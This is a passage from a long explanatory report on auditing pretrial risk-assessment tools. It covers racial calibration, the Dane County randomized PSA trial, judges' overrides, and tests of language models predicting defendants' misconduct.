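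Leaving jailed defendants out of the audit can be worse. Suppose that 30 percent of Black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants would miss court if everyone were released. The court randomly assigns defendants to two judges with equal caseloads.

| | Released by strict judge | Of those, missed court | Released by lenient judge | Of those, missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 70% | 20% | 85% | 25% |
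| White defendants | 80% | 26% | 90% | 28% |

Black and white defendants are equally risky, but the court has jailed more of the risky Black defendants than of the risky white ones. As a result, among all released people, about 23 percent of Black defendants and 27 percent of white defendants missed court. An auditor who looked only at released people would wrongly conclude that Black defendants were safer, and that a tool giving both groups the same average score was biased against Black people.

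Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, correct this by extending the comparison between strict and lenient judges who are assigned cases by chance. In the example, releasing another 15 percent of Black defendants raises their failure rate by 5 points. Continuing at the same rate for another 15 percent, to a judge who would release everyone, gives a failure rate of 30 percent. For white defendants, each additional 10 percent released adds 2 points, and the failure rate also reaches 30 percent when everyone is released.

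With that figure, the auditor can calculate how often the judges jailed people who would have attended court. Of every 100 Black defendants, 70 would have attended. The two judges together released about 60 of those 70, so they needlessly jailed 14 percent of them. They released 62 of every 70 white defendants who would have attended, needlessly jailing 11 percent. The auditor can repeat the calculation for people who would have missed court, and so compare the treatment of Black and white defendants who would behave alike. When Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applied their method to New York City judges, about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants remained after this correction. The other third reflected differences in risk.

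Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, adapt the method to test an algorithm. They draw the line separately for people at or below each risk score to estimate how everyone in that group would have behaved if released. This requires a sensible guess about the shape of the line beyond the most lenient judge. They tried straight lines, local fits and a version that only bounds the missing part, and got similar results. Unlike the Philadelphia and Miami study of detention, this approach does not require that a strict judge would jail everyone a lenient judge would.

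### From the score to the recommendation

Even if scores are calibrated, the cut-offs can affect groups differently, so the recommendations need to be tested separately. The table shows the share of people whom New York's tools recommended for release on recognizance. The third row comes from *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020), and the last from the revalidation.

| Tool and cases | Black | Hispanic | White |
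|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 tool, 2014 cases | 32% | 36% | 41% |
| New tool, projected on 2014 cases | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| New tool in use, November 2019 to March 2020 | 84% | 86% | 84% |
| New tool in use, 2022 and 2023 | 85% | 86% | 81% |

The projection showed a slight advantage for white people, but once the tool was in use, that advantage disappeared and then reversed. One possible reason is a change in who gets a score. A state law that took effect in January 2020 required police to give more people a ticket to appear in court instead of holding them, and the agency does not assess people who receive these tickets.

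Goh and colleagues think these figures ease the worry that risk tools wrongly classify Black and Hispanic people as high risk. The figures help, but similar recommendation rates across groups don't show that the recommendations were right equally often. Auditors also need calibration and error rates from the new cases to check this.

### The PSA and the federal tool by race

The largest test of the PSA by race used 164,597 cases from Kentucky. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, in *The Public Safety Assessment*, found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66 overall and 0.61 to 0.63 for Black defendants, so the scores ranked Black defendants slightly less well. They also checked for bias with a regression, as Flores and colleagues had done for COMPAS:

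ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × race + b₃ × (score × race).

If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, a given score means the same risk for both races. If b₃ is not zero, each extra point corresponds to a larger increase in risk for one race than for the other. In Kentucky, the failure-to-appear score showed this difference, but the scores for new arrests and new violent arrests showed no significant difference.

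Other places got different answers. National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies' *Pretrial Assessments* (2024) collects results from 17 validation studies, including these.

| PSA site | Missed court | New arrest | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Differs by race | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| San Francisco | Differs by race and ethnicity | No difference by race or ethnicity | Differs by race |
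| Pierce County, Washington | No difference found | No difference found | No difference found |

In Fulton County, Georgia, and Thurston County, Washington, researchers found no sign that the PSA overstated risk for people of color. In Harris County, Texas, some differences between Black and white defendants were statistically significant, but they were small or favored Black defendants on one scale and white defendants on another. Results from one place therefore don't show whether the PSA is fair in another.

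*Revalidation of the Federal PTRA* (2019) tested the federal courts' tool on 85,369 defendants, comparing its predictions by race, ethnicity and sex. A 2018 summary of the same work by Cohen and colleagues concluded that the tool predicts violations regardless of the defendant's race, ethnicity or sex. They worked for the office that runs the tool, but a more serious limitation is that the sample leaves out everyone federal judges kept in jail. If those judges jail risky defendants of one race more readily, the comparison could be misleading in the same way as in the two-judge example.

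The association's review labels each study "yes" or "no" for racial bias, and most get a "no". The Kentucky study gets a "no" despite the result for missed court dates. The study of Bernalillo County, New Mexico, also gets a "no", although researchers there found differences by race, some of them noteworthy, that were not statistically significant. A lack of statistical significance can mean that the groups are alike, or only that the study had too few people to tell.

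In New York's 2014 data, only 580 people had scores of 0 to 3. If about 12 percent of them were white, as in the data overall, the white attendance rate of 38.8 percent is based on around 70 people and has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. At the top score, the same calculation gives a margin of less than one point. Answering only "no" hides this difference, so an audit should print the margin next to each rate.

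### When arrests are a biased record

Goh and colleagues point out that most of the tools auditors have found to disadvantage Black and Hispanic people predict new arrests, whereas New York City's tool predicts court attendance. Also in New York City, the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2019) tested a research tool that was about equally accurate across racial groups but wrongly classified Black defendants as high risk more often.

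Unequal policing could produce a bias that none of the calibration tests above would detect. Suppose 30 percent of people in both Group A and Group B commit an offence while released. Police arrest two in three of the offenders in Group A and one in three in Group B, so the arrest rates are 20 and 10 percent. A tool that scores everyone in Group A at 20 percent and everyone in Group B at 10 percent is perfectly calibrated for arrests, but it rates Group A as twice as risky even though both groups offend at the same rate.

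Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, propose a way to test how much unequal chances of arrest affect a fairness audit. Since nobody knows the true offending rates, the auditor assumes various gaps in the chance of arrest and recalculates the fairness measures under each. On two criminal justice datasets, they found that even small gaps could cast doubt on the original conclusion. An audit of a PSA arrest score could include the same test and report how unequal policing would have to be to change the result.

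Removing social factors from the formula only partly corrects bias. DeMichele and colleagues favour tools based on criminal history, but acknowledge that this would not eliminate bias from heavier enforcement against people of color. Missed court dates depend less on the police, but judges still decide when to issue a warrant, and people who are arrested more often have more court dates to miss.

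### What an audit of the score alone misses

Even when a risk score is fair, the matrix that converts it into a release recommendation can be unfair. New York's tool sets the highest cut-off for people charged with violent felonies. Yet in the 2014 data, 9.7 percent of released people with such charges missed court, compared with 13.7 percent of those charged with misdemeanours. The developers considered a single cut-off for all charges, but projected that it would increase missed court dates in violent felony cases by 41 percent, because many more of those defendants would be released. They made a policy choice to keep the number of missed dates stable within each type of charge. As a result, two people with the same chance of returning to court can get different recommendations, and an audit of the scores would not reveal this.

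Judges may depart from a tool's recommendation more often for one group than for another. Goh and colleagues studied 251,917 New York City cases from 2021 to 2023. In violent felony cases, the tool recommended release on recognizance for 78 percent of Black people, 78 percent of Hispanic people and 77 percent of white people. The next table shows what judges did in cases with that recommendation.

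| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released on recognizance | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Judge set bail | 44% | 39% | 29% |

After adjustment for charges, criminal history, housing and other factors, Black people were still 9 percentage points less likely than white people to be released on recognizance. The data had only broad categories of charge, so differences in the seriousness of the allegations could explain some of the remaining gap. It is also unclear how many judges looked at the recommendation. Still, an audit of the tool alone would have found near-equality, even though the court's outcomes differed widely by race. The Intercept (2020) describes a similar pattern in Kentucky, where a 2019 study found that judges were more likely to override moderate scores and set cash bail when the defendant was Black.

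A tool with some bias may be better or worse than judges working without a tool. When a 2021 study found that Minnesota's tool overstated risk for some racial groups and understated it for others, the committee in charge kept the tool while seeking improvements, because it believed that most cases would turn out worse without one. Checking that belief requires data on decisions by judges who had no score. New York's 2014 records allow only a partial comparison, because those judges had the old tool. They released 70 percent of white defendants and 63 percent of Black defendants on recognizance at the first appearance, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. The projected gap in the new tool's recommendations was 4.3 points, but the gap in releases would have been the same only if judges had followed every recommendation.

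## What judges do with a score, and what follows

A risk score can affect defendants only through the decisions judges make after seeing it. To learn whether it improves those decisions, researchers need to know what judges would have decided without it. The best evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received scores in a randomly selected set of cases.

### The Dane County trial

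The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and covered people still in custody at their first appearance. The county used case numbers to split the cases into two groups, according to Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019). In one group, the court commissioner who decides on release (called the judge below), the prosecutor and the defence lawyer saw a paper printout with the PSA scores and the release matrix's recommendation. In the other group, nobody in the courtroom had the printout, but the researchers could still work out what the matrix would have recommended.

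In September 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues published their analysis of the interim data, which covers 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of those in the trial. They used only first arrests, to limit the chance that a printout in one case influenced the decision in another. The table compares the judge's decisions with the matrix's recommendations. A signature bond allows a defendant to be released without depositing money.

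| Matrix recommendation | Judge's decision | Printout withheld (943 cases) | Printout shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases without the printout and 24.5 percent with it. The printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. But the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so the judge set cash bail in 25.2 percent of cases without the printout and 25.6 percent with it.

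### Judge, judge with score, and score alone

More agreement with the recommendations is an improvement only if the recommendations are right. Here a false negative is a signature bond for someone who then engages in misconduct, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have done so on a signature bond. Court records show the false negatives but not the false positives, because they can't show how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. This is known as the selective labels problem.

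Randomisation avoids this problem when the comparison is between the judge with and without the printout. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people. Without the printout, the judge gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 180 are arrested again and 570 are not. With it, the judge again gives 750 signature bonds, but 170 people are arrested again and 580 are not, so there are ten fewer false negatives. Nobody knows how many people in either group would not have been arrested again if all had received signature bonds, but the number should be about the same in both because people were assigned at random. Ten more of those people received signature bonds in the second group, so ten fewer of them must have faced cash bail, which brings the number of mistakes the printout prevented to 20.

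In the real trial, the printout had no statistically significant effect on false negatives, false positives or the two combined. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests in an earlier version of the paper. The best rule they found for using the PSA selectively was to show the judge the printout only when a person had a violence flag and fairly high scores on both other scales. This rule reduced the share of wrong decisions by one percentage point.

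Testing the matrix without a judge is harder, because no defendant's release depended on the matrix alone. The researchers could only calculate a range, using the cases where judge and matrix disagreed. In 195 of the 943 cases without a printout, the matrix recommended cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond, so the records show what each person did next. If a quarter of those 195 people had a new arrest, the same rate as in the whole sample, following the matrix would have avoided 49 false negatives and created 146 false positives.

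In another 89 cases, the judge set cash bail against the matrix's recommendation, so it is unknown how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. If all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, following the matrix would have avoided 89 false positives. Even in that best case, the matrix would have had 57 more false positives than the judge.

The published analysis, which uses the actual outcomes and both groups, also found that the matrix alone would have imposed substantially more unneeded cash bail than the judge did. For non-white defendants, the matrix also had a significantly higher overall share of wrong decisions when the outcome was a new arrest. The differences in false negatives were generally too uncertain to show which did better. The same method works for any rule that produces a recommendation for every case, and the researchers also applied it to a language model.

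Whether the judge did better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. In the illustration's best case, the matrix has 57 more false positives and 49 fewer false negatives, so it does worse if a false positive is more than 0.86 times as bad as a false negative (49/57). In the real data, after allowing for chance, the judge did better on new arrests if a false positive was at least 1.78 times as bad, on missed court dates at 1.63 times, and on violent arrests at 0.35 times. The ratio for violent arrests is low because they are so rare that nearly all cash bail is unneeded by that standard, which counts against the stricter decision-maker. At the lower ratios tested, neither the judge nor the matrix was reliably better.

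The matrix can still be defended. Its cut-offs roughly fit the view that a false negative is twice as bad as a false positive (a ratio of 0.5). On that view, the trial does not show that the judge handled the risk of new arrests or missed court dates better than the matrix would have.

### The final results

The full trial, with two years of follow-up, confirmed that the PSA changed some decisions. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that among people with a new-arrest score of 5, 45 percent received a signature bond when the judge had the printout, compared with 58 percent when the judge did not. Most of the difference was a shift to bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19 percent without the printout to 30 percent with it.

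The changes had no detectable effect on what happened next, though the county had hoped for improvements. New arrests occurred in 28 percent of cases with the PSA printout and 27 percent without it. Missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have ranked people poorly in Dane County, where rates of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. Cash bail may also rarely change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would have misconduct on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either.

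If the second explanation is right, the trial had little chance of finding a benefit. The printout raised agreement with the recommendation in about 6 percent of cases. If 5 percent of the people in those cases responded to bail, the printout would have changed the behaviour of about 3 people in every 1,000. More decisions may have changed, because some probably moved away from the recommendation, but even an effect several times as large would be difficult to detect. A better score would not help much, because the bail decision has so little effect on misconduct.

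The printout may still have had one benefit, since Greiner and colleagues found in their interim report that the type and amount of bail varied less when the judge had it. Someone who wants courts to treat similar defendants alike could value this consistency, provided there was no good reason for the differences the printout removed.

The accuracy analysis assumes that the printout affected defendants' conduct only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. But the matrix also recommended a level of supervision, and check-ins with an officer may affect conduct too. The lawyers' access to the printout also complicates the accuracy results, because part of its effect on the judge may have come through their arguments.

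### When judges override an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk tool. Their study covered October 2016 to March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research digest of their paper. Judges overrode the tool for 12 percent of the defendants it recommended for release and 54 percent of those it recommended for detention.

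A judge may override the algorithm because they disagree with it about a person's risk, or because they are willing to accept more or less risk. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them have misconduct, a rate of 17.5 percent. The algorithm would instead release the 80 people with the lowest scores. If 12 of those would have had misconduct, its rate is 15 percent. The judge's rate is 2.5 percentage points higher, and strictness can't explain the difference because both release 80 people. Judges had jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released, so the researchers estimated those people's conduct from lenient judges' cases.

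Misconduct rates under judges' decisions were on average 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, higher than they would have been under the algorithm's. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges could have reduced misconduct by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges had similar experience, politics and demographics, though the worse ones were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar kinds of defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the person could afford bail, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also reacted more to unrelated events.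 After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points.

The worse judges relied more on cash bail, which may account for some of their errors. When a judge sets bail at $5,000, release depends on whether the defendant can pay, so a risky defendant with money goes home while a safe one who can't raise it stays in jail.

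### Why the two studies point different ways

Dane County's judge seems to have done better than the tool, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse. Override rates were almost the same in both places, so they do not explain the difference.

| | Dane County, printout shown | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release, judge was stricter | 11% | 12% |
| Tool recommended cash bail or detention, judge was more lenient | 48% | 54% |

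The biggest difference between the tool and the judge is the threshold. Dane County's matrix recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, and the judge set it in about 25 percent. A rule that restricts many more people will usually have more false positives, even if it ranks people by risk more accurately. Suppose 25 of 100 defendants would be arrested again. A judge sets cash bail for 25 people, of whom 9 would be arrested and 16 would not. A tool recommends it for 36 people, of whom 16 would be arrested and 20 would not. The tool has more false positives, but if it flagged only the 25 people with the highest scores, it might correctly flag 12 and wrongly flag 13, which is better than the judge on both measures.

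Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by holding the release rate fixed, but Ben-Michael and colleagues did not. The Dane County result is therefore evidence against following that matrix at its existing cut-offs, but it does not show that the judge was better than the PSA at telling risky people from safe ones.

The number of judges matters too. One commissioner handled most of the hearings in the Dane County trial. If one judge in ten can beat an algorithm, that commissioner may or may not have been one of them. The algorithms also differed. If the PSA did rank people poorly in Dane County, it would have been easier to beat than a tool that ranked them well.

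The choice of outcome probably explains less. Angelova and colleagues counted a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct, but got similar results when they analyzed each separately, looked at violent arrests, or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. However, they defined the decision by whether a person got out before the case ended, whereas the Dane County analysis counts cash bail as the strict decision even if the person paid it the same day.

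The two results are therefore compatible. A tool can rank people by risk better than most judges do and still come with a matrix that restricts too many people. The Dane County comparison has the stronger design because it uses randomisation and reports a range where outcomes are unknown. The mid-Atlantic study has to estimate how jailed people would have behaved if released, but it covers many judges and addresses the more useful question about their skill.

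### How judges explain their use of scores

The judges Esthappan interviewed in four urban courts used the scores selectively, depending on the case. One judge said that a score helped most when there was no time to read the file. Another found very high and very low scores useful but learned little from those in the middle.

Many judges set a score aside when it clashed with their view of the charge. Judge Garcia thought that tools exaggerated the risk of a 62-year-old with a long record and a tenth of a gram of crack, and understated the risk of people carrying guns with high-capacity magazines. Esthappan later watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing a client's low score, and order detention because of such a weapon. The tool did not count weapons, so she may have made good use of information it lacked. She may also have had the kind of reaction to a vivid fact that made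 many judges in the mid-Atlantic city less accurate, and she is unlikely ever to find out which it was.

Elections and newspapers push judges towards caution. Judges in one county said they did not want to appear in tomorrow's paper for a decision made today. A judge may face public anger if a released person hurts someone, but faces nothing similar for jailing someone who was safe. A score can protect a judge from criticism. Judge Hall admitted to citing the score when a victim wanted someone locked up and the judge thought release was right. But a judge takes a political risk by releasing someone despite a high score, and not by detaining someone despite a low one.

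This may be why judges report more agreement with the tools than their decisions show. Esthappan cites a 2019 national survey in which 79 percent of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations. A judge could honestly give that answer and still release half of the people the tool recommended detaining, because most recommendations are for release.

### What happens when judges comply more often

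Courts could press judges to follow recommendations more closely. The best evidence on the likely effects is *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), from the research institute RAND. The study found that 15 percent of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. When judges departed from the tool, they often did so because they put more weight on criminal history and the seriousness of the charge.

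Judges who usually followed the tool's recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did. Defendants assigned to the two groups of judges had the same recidivism rate, and racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges complied more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the low-compliance judges followed the tool more often, courts could release more people and reduce racial disparities without reducing public safety.

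That conclusion depends on the two kinds of judge having had comparable defendants. This needs checking because the area a judge represents helped predict compliance. Half of the variation between judges could not be explained from the data. An equal recidivism rate also does not mean that the extra people released all came to court. In the study of Philadelphia and Miami, detention greatly reduced missed court dates, so a court that released many more people would probably see more missed dates.

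The effect of following the tool also depends on whether the judge or the tool is stricter. Following it meant more release in the RAND study, but it would have meant more cash bail in Dane County, where a judge who always followed the matrix would have set cash bail in about 36 percent of cases instead of 25.

### Statewide reforms

Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score since 2011. According to Esthappan, Megan Stevenson's 2018 evaluation found that judges' use of the scores rose sharply, then fell just as sharply while officials' early support for the tool faded. An evaluation covering only the first year would have missed the decline. A separate 2019 study by Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode moderate scores more often for Black defendants.

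Comparing a state before and after a reform cannot easily separate the tool's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. Dane County shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Greiner and colleagues report that around the time the county adopted the PSA, it also held first appearances earlier, expanded text-message reminders and used citations more often in place of arrests. Anyone comparing 2016 with 2018 could have credited the PSA with the results of all these changes. The trial avoided this mistake because the other changes applied equally to cases with and without the PSA printout.

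New Jersey had no such comparison group. In January 2017 it introduced the PSA statewide under a law that also nearly ended cash bail and gave judges wider power to order detention outright. A later fall in the jail population therefore reflects the whole reform, not just the PSA. Much of it could have happened without the scores, since nearly ending cash bail would itself reduce the number of people jailed for failing to pay. To isolate the PSA's effect, New Jersey would have had to apply the new law everywhere but withhold the scores in some cases.

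### How judges' use changes over time

Even a randomised trial can mislead if judges' decisions change as they get used to a score. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials and found that only 51 took account of this. The problem is worst when a trial randomises case by case, as Dane County's did, because the same judge then sees the score in half of the cases, which differs from seeing it in all of them.

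One of their models describes a judge who comes to rely on the tool more with use. In a simplified form, the chance that the judge agrees with a recommendation is

q + Z × (b + s × E),

where q is the chance of agreement without the tool, Z is 1 if the judge sees the recommendation in this case and 0 if not, b is the immediate effect of seeing it, E is the share of recent cases in which the judge saw one, and s is the effect of that habit.

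Suppose q is 70 percent, close to the Dane County figure, b is 2 percentage points and s is 7. In a trial that shows the score in half of the cases, E is about 0.5, so seeing the recommendation raises agreement by 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5 points. If the court then uses the tool in every case, E is 1 and the effect grows to 2 + 7 = 9 points. If the judge instead tires of the tool, so that b is 9 and s is −7, the trial still finds an effect of 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 points, but the effect shrinks to 2 points with full use. The 5.6-point increase in Dane County could fit either pattern, though it may fit neither.

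Seeing scores in some cases may also change how judges decide cases without them. A judge who learns from the printouts that recent missed court dates matter more than old ones might apply that lesson when there is no printout. Both groups of decisions would then improve, and the trial would understate the benefit. Wang and Baiocchi note that an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial tested whether a printout in one case affected later decisions and found no sign that it did, but that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

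One recommended trial design randomises decision-makers instead of cases. Some would always have the tool, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it at different times. Comparing new users with long-standing ones would show the effect of habit. Comparing people who had just lost the tool with people who never had it would show whether using it had improved or weakened their own judgment. A trial with five time periods would need at least ten decision-makers, one for each pattern of use, and many more for precise results.

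## Language models given the same facts as the risk tools

A language model can make the same kind of prediction as a risk tool from a written description of a defendant's record. Researchers have tested this since 2022, mostly with the COMPAS data from Broward County. The models were usually about as accurate as the existing tools or slightly worse, and several predicted reoffending too often. Only one test used the facts and decisions of real bail hearings, and in that test the language model would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did.

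All the models in these tests are now old, and nobody appears to have published a test in which a model released since late 2025 predicts defendants' behavior. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) had eleven models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, write code for risk models. But on direct prediction of reoffending, they cite *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024), which tested models from two years earlier.

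### Turning a record into a prompt

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, describe a prompt with three parts. It names the population the person comes from, lists the facts about the person, and asks a question. For the 23-year-old in the earlier car theft example, the prompt might look like this:

> This information describes a person arrested in Dane County, Wisconsin.
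> Age: 23. Current charge: felony car theft. Other charges pending: yes. Prior misdemeanour convictions: one. Missed court dates in the past two years: one.
> If released, will this person miss a court date? A: Yes. B: No.

The first line matters because the same facts can mean different risks in different places. Rates of missed court dates differed widely even between the two New Mexico districts. Software that fits a risk formula to local cases picks up the local rate automatically. A language model has only the prompt and the general knowledge it gained in training, so it is unlikely to get the percentages right if the prompt leaves out the local rate.

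### Getting a yes, a no or a percentage

The simplest method is to ask the model for a yes or no answer. This loses a lot of information. If the question is whether misconduct is likely, people with risks of 5 percent and 45 percent should both get a "no", but a court that restricts people above 25 percent needs to tell them apart.

A second method uses the probabilities that a language model calculates for every possible next word or piece of a word as it writes. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.24 and "B" a probability of 0.56, the risk score is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56), or 30 percent. Some companies do not let users see these probabilities, but users can ask the model to state a percentage instead.

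Cruz and colleagues used US census records to compare the two ways of getting a percentage from 17 language models. One task was to predict from facts such as age and occupation whether a person earned more than $50,000. This resembles a court question because people with identical facts can have different outcomes.

The internal probabilities ranked people well but were badly calibrated. Models trained only to continue text gave scores too close to the middle. Models further trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use, gave scores too extreme. Asking these models to state a percentage made them much better calibrated and only slightly worse at ranking.

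Suppose a model gives 100 defendants a 90 percent chance of misconduct and another 100 a 10 percent chance, but 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second actually commit misconduct. The AUC is 0.60, the same as if the model had predicted the correct rates of 60 and 40 percent. But the predictions are off by 30 percentage points, and a court that releases everyone below 25 percent would release the whole second group. Cruz and colleagues measure such errors with the *expected calibration error*. They sort people into ten score bands, find the gap between the average score and the actual rate in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of people in each band. The expected calibration error in this example is 0.30.

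A court with enough local data could fix this by replacing each stated figure with the rate it observed among people who got that figure, but that would not correct a poor ranking.

### Wording, random variation and refusals

Unlike a PSA score, a language model's answer may change when nothing important about the person has changed, or change in the wrong direction when something has.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 people from the COMPAS data. They then made each person's record better or worse, for instance by changing the number of earlier crimes, and asked again. For 78 people (5 percent), the model first denied bail but granted it when the record was worse. This cannot happen with the PSA, because a worse record never lowers its score.

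The same researchers asked language models 104 questions about future events, such as whether one variety's share of world banana exports would fall below half, and worded each question in several equivalent ways. GPT-3.5-turbo's probabilities differed by more than 20 percentage points on 31 percent of the questions, and GPT-4's did on 12.5 percent. The researchers also repeated identical questions to measure random variation. It explained less than a fifth of the large differences, so most of them came from the wording.

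GPT-4 was more consistent than its predecessor on most of the checks, and current models may well be more consistent still. A court could easily test them, because the checks don't require knowing what the defendants later did.

Users can reduce random variation in a language model's answers by setting its *temperature* to zero. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less probable word. Even at zero, some commercial models occasionally give different answers to the same prompt.

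A model may also give no usable answer. In the tests by Mallari and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes wrote several paragraphs about why it could not predict the future, then either refused or answered "yes". Meta's Llama 3.2 refused in a few words, and Mistral NeMo, a smaller open model, returned blank text. Refusals were uncommon with the basic prompt, but a court would need a rule for them, because counting a refusal as a "no" would have a very different effect from counting it as a "yes".

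### Llama 3 and the Dane County judge

The most relevant test comes from the Dane County trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Meta's open model Llama 3 the PSA inputs for the 1,891 interim cases. They compared its decisions with those the judge made without a PSA printout, using the method they had developed to evaluate the release matrix.

The prompt tells the model that it is a judge in Dane County who must choose between release on recognizance and cash bail. It describes 12 characteristics drawn from the PSA inputs and gives the person's value for each. The model must answer 0 for release or 1 for cash bail, and then explain its decision. The researchers used settings that make the model always return the same output for the same prompt.

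The prompt is vague about how bad each kind of error is. Its instructions are to release the person if the risk of unnecessary incarceration is "too high", and to assign cash bail if the risks of a missed court date, new crime and new violent crime are "too high". Both conditions could hold for the same defendant. The prompt does not include a cost ratio, a threshold or the local rate of misconduct, so the model had to set its own threshold for "too high". If the prompt had stated that a false negative was twice as bad as a false positive, the cost formula would have given a threshold of one third.

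Llama 3 was harsher than the judge, with substantially more false positives for all three outcomes among men, women, white people and non-white people. The difference in false negatives was generally not statistically significant, so the extra cash bail did not clearly reduce the number of people who got a signature bond and then had misconduct. The version published in 2025 keeps this conclusion but reports only the results for new arrests.

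This is good evidence against letting Llama 3 decide cases with that prompt, but weaker evidence about how well it can predict. Like the release matrix, Llama 3 may have ranked people reasonably well but used the wrong cut-off for imposing cash bail. A fairer test would have the model estimate a probability, then set the cut-off so that the model and the judge impose cash bail equally often. The judge also had information the model lacked, because the lawyers at the hearing could describe the evidence and the person's circumstances.

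The researchers tested only one language model and describe only one prompt. Ben-Michael and colleagues have published the trial data and their code, so it should not be difficult to repeat the test with a current model and explicit weights for each kind of error.

### Tests on the COMPAS data

The older tests on the COMPAS data are less relevant to bail decisions, because the outcome is a new offence within two years and the data have the flaws described earlier. However, they do compare language models with a risk tool and with laypeople on the same defendants.

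Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic were among the first to try this, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They thought that nobody should use language models for this purpose, but wanted to show that a model can develop a harmful ability without anyone planning it. They gave the models the descriptions that Dressel and Farid had shown to online workers, along with a few solved examples. Larger models were more accurate, and the largest was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS.

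COMPAS's false positive rate (how often it predicted reoffending for people who did not reoffend) was 1.92 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. For the largest language model tested, the ratio was 1.5 when the prompt left out race and 2.21 when it included race.

The model's false positive rates were much lower than COMPAS's for both groups, although the second figure makes the model look worse. With race in the prompt, its rates were 30 percent for Black defendants and 12.6 percent for white defendants, compared with 45 and 24 percent for COMPAS. (The model's rates imply a ratio of about 2.4, not 2.21, and Ganguli and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.) The ratio often rises when a tool flags fewer people, as COMPAS's does if only high scores count as flags, so a fair comparison would have the model and COMPAS flag the same number of people.

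*Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) found a larger racial gap with GPT-3.5. The share of people the model predicted would reoffend differed by 42 percentage points between Black defendants and everyone else. Leaving race out of the prompt reduced the gap to 24 points. Some of the remaining gap could have come from COMPAS, since its risk rating was one of the facts given to the model.

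Mallari and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison. They gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo the same 1,000 defendants that Dressel and Farid had used, so they could compare the models with both COMPAS and the majority vote of 20 online workers. In each prompt, they described the defendant's age, sex, charge and record in full sentences and asked whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years.

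All three language models predicted reoffending too often. In the data, 47.6 percent of the defendants reoffended, and COMPAS and the workers predicted roughly that share. The language models' average accuracy was still within two percentage points of COMPAS's, and the best model nearly matched COMPAS when the prompt included race. Adding race usually improved accuracy, but it lowered it for some models on some groups, with no clear pattern.

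The models agreed with the workers much more than with COMPAS, as the table shows.

| Comparison | Share of defendants with the same prediction |
|---|---|
| Language models and online workers | 83–87% |
| Language models and COMPAS | 60–67% |
| Online workers and COMPAS | 69% |

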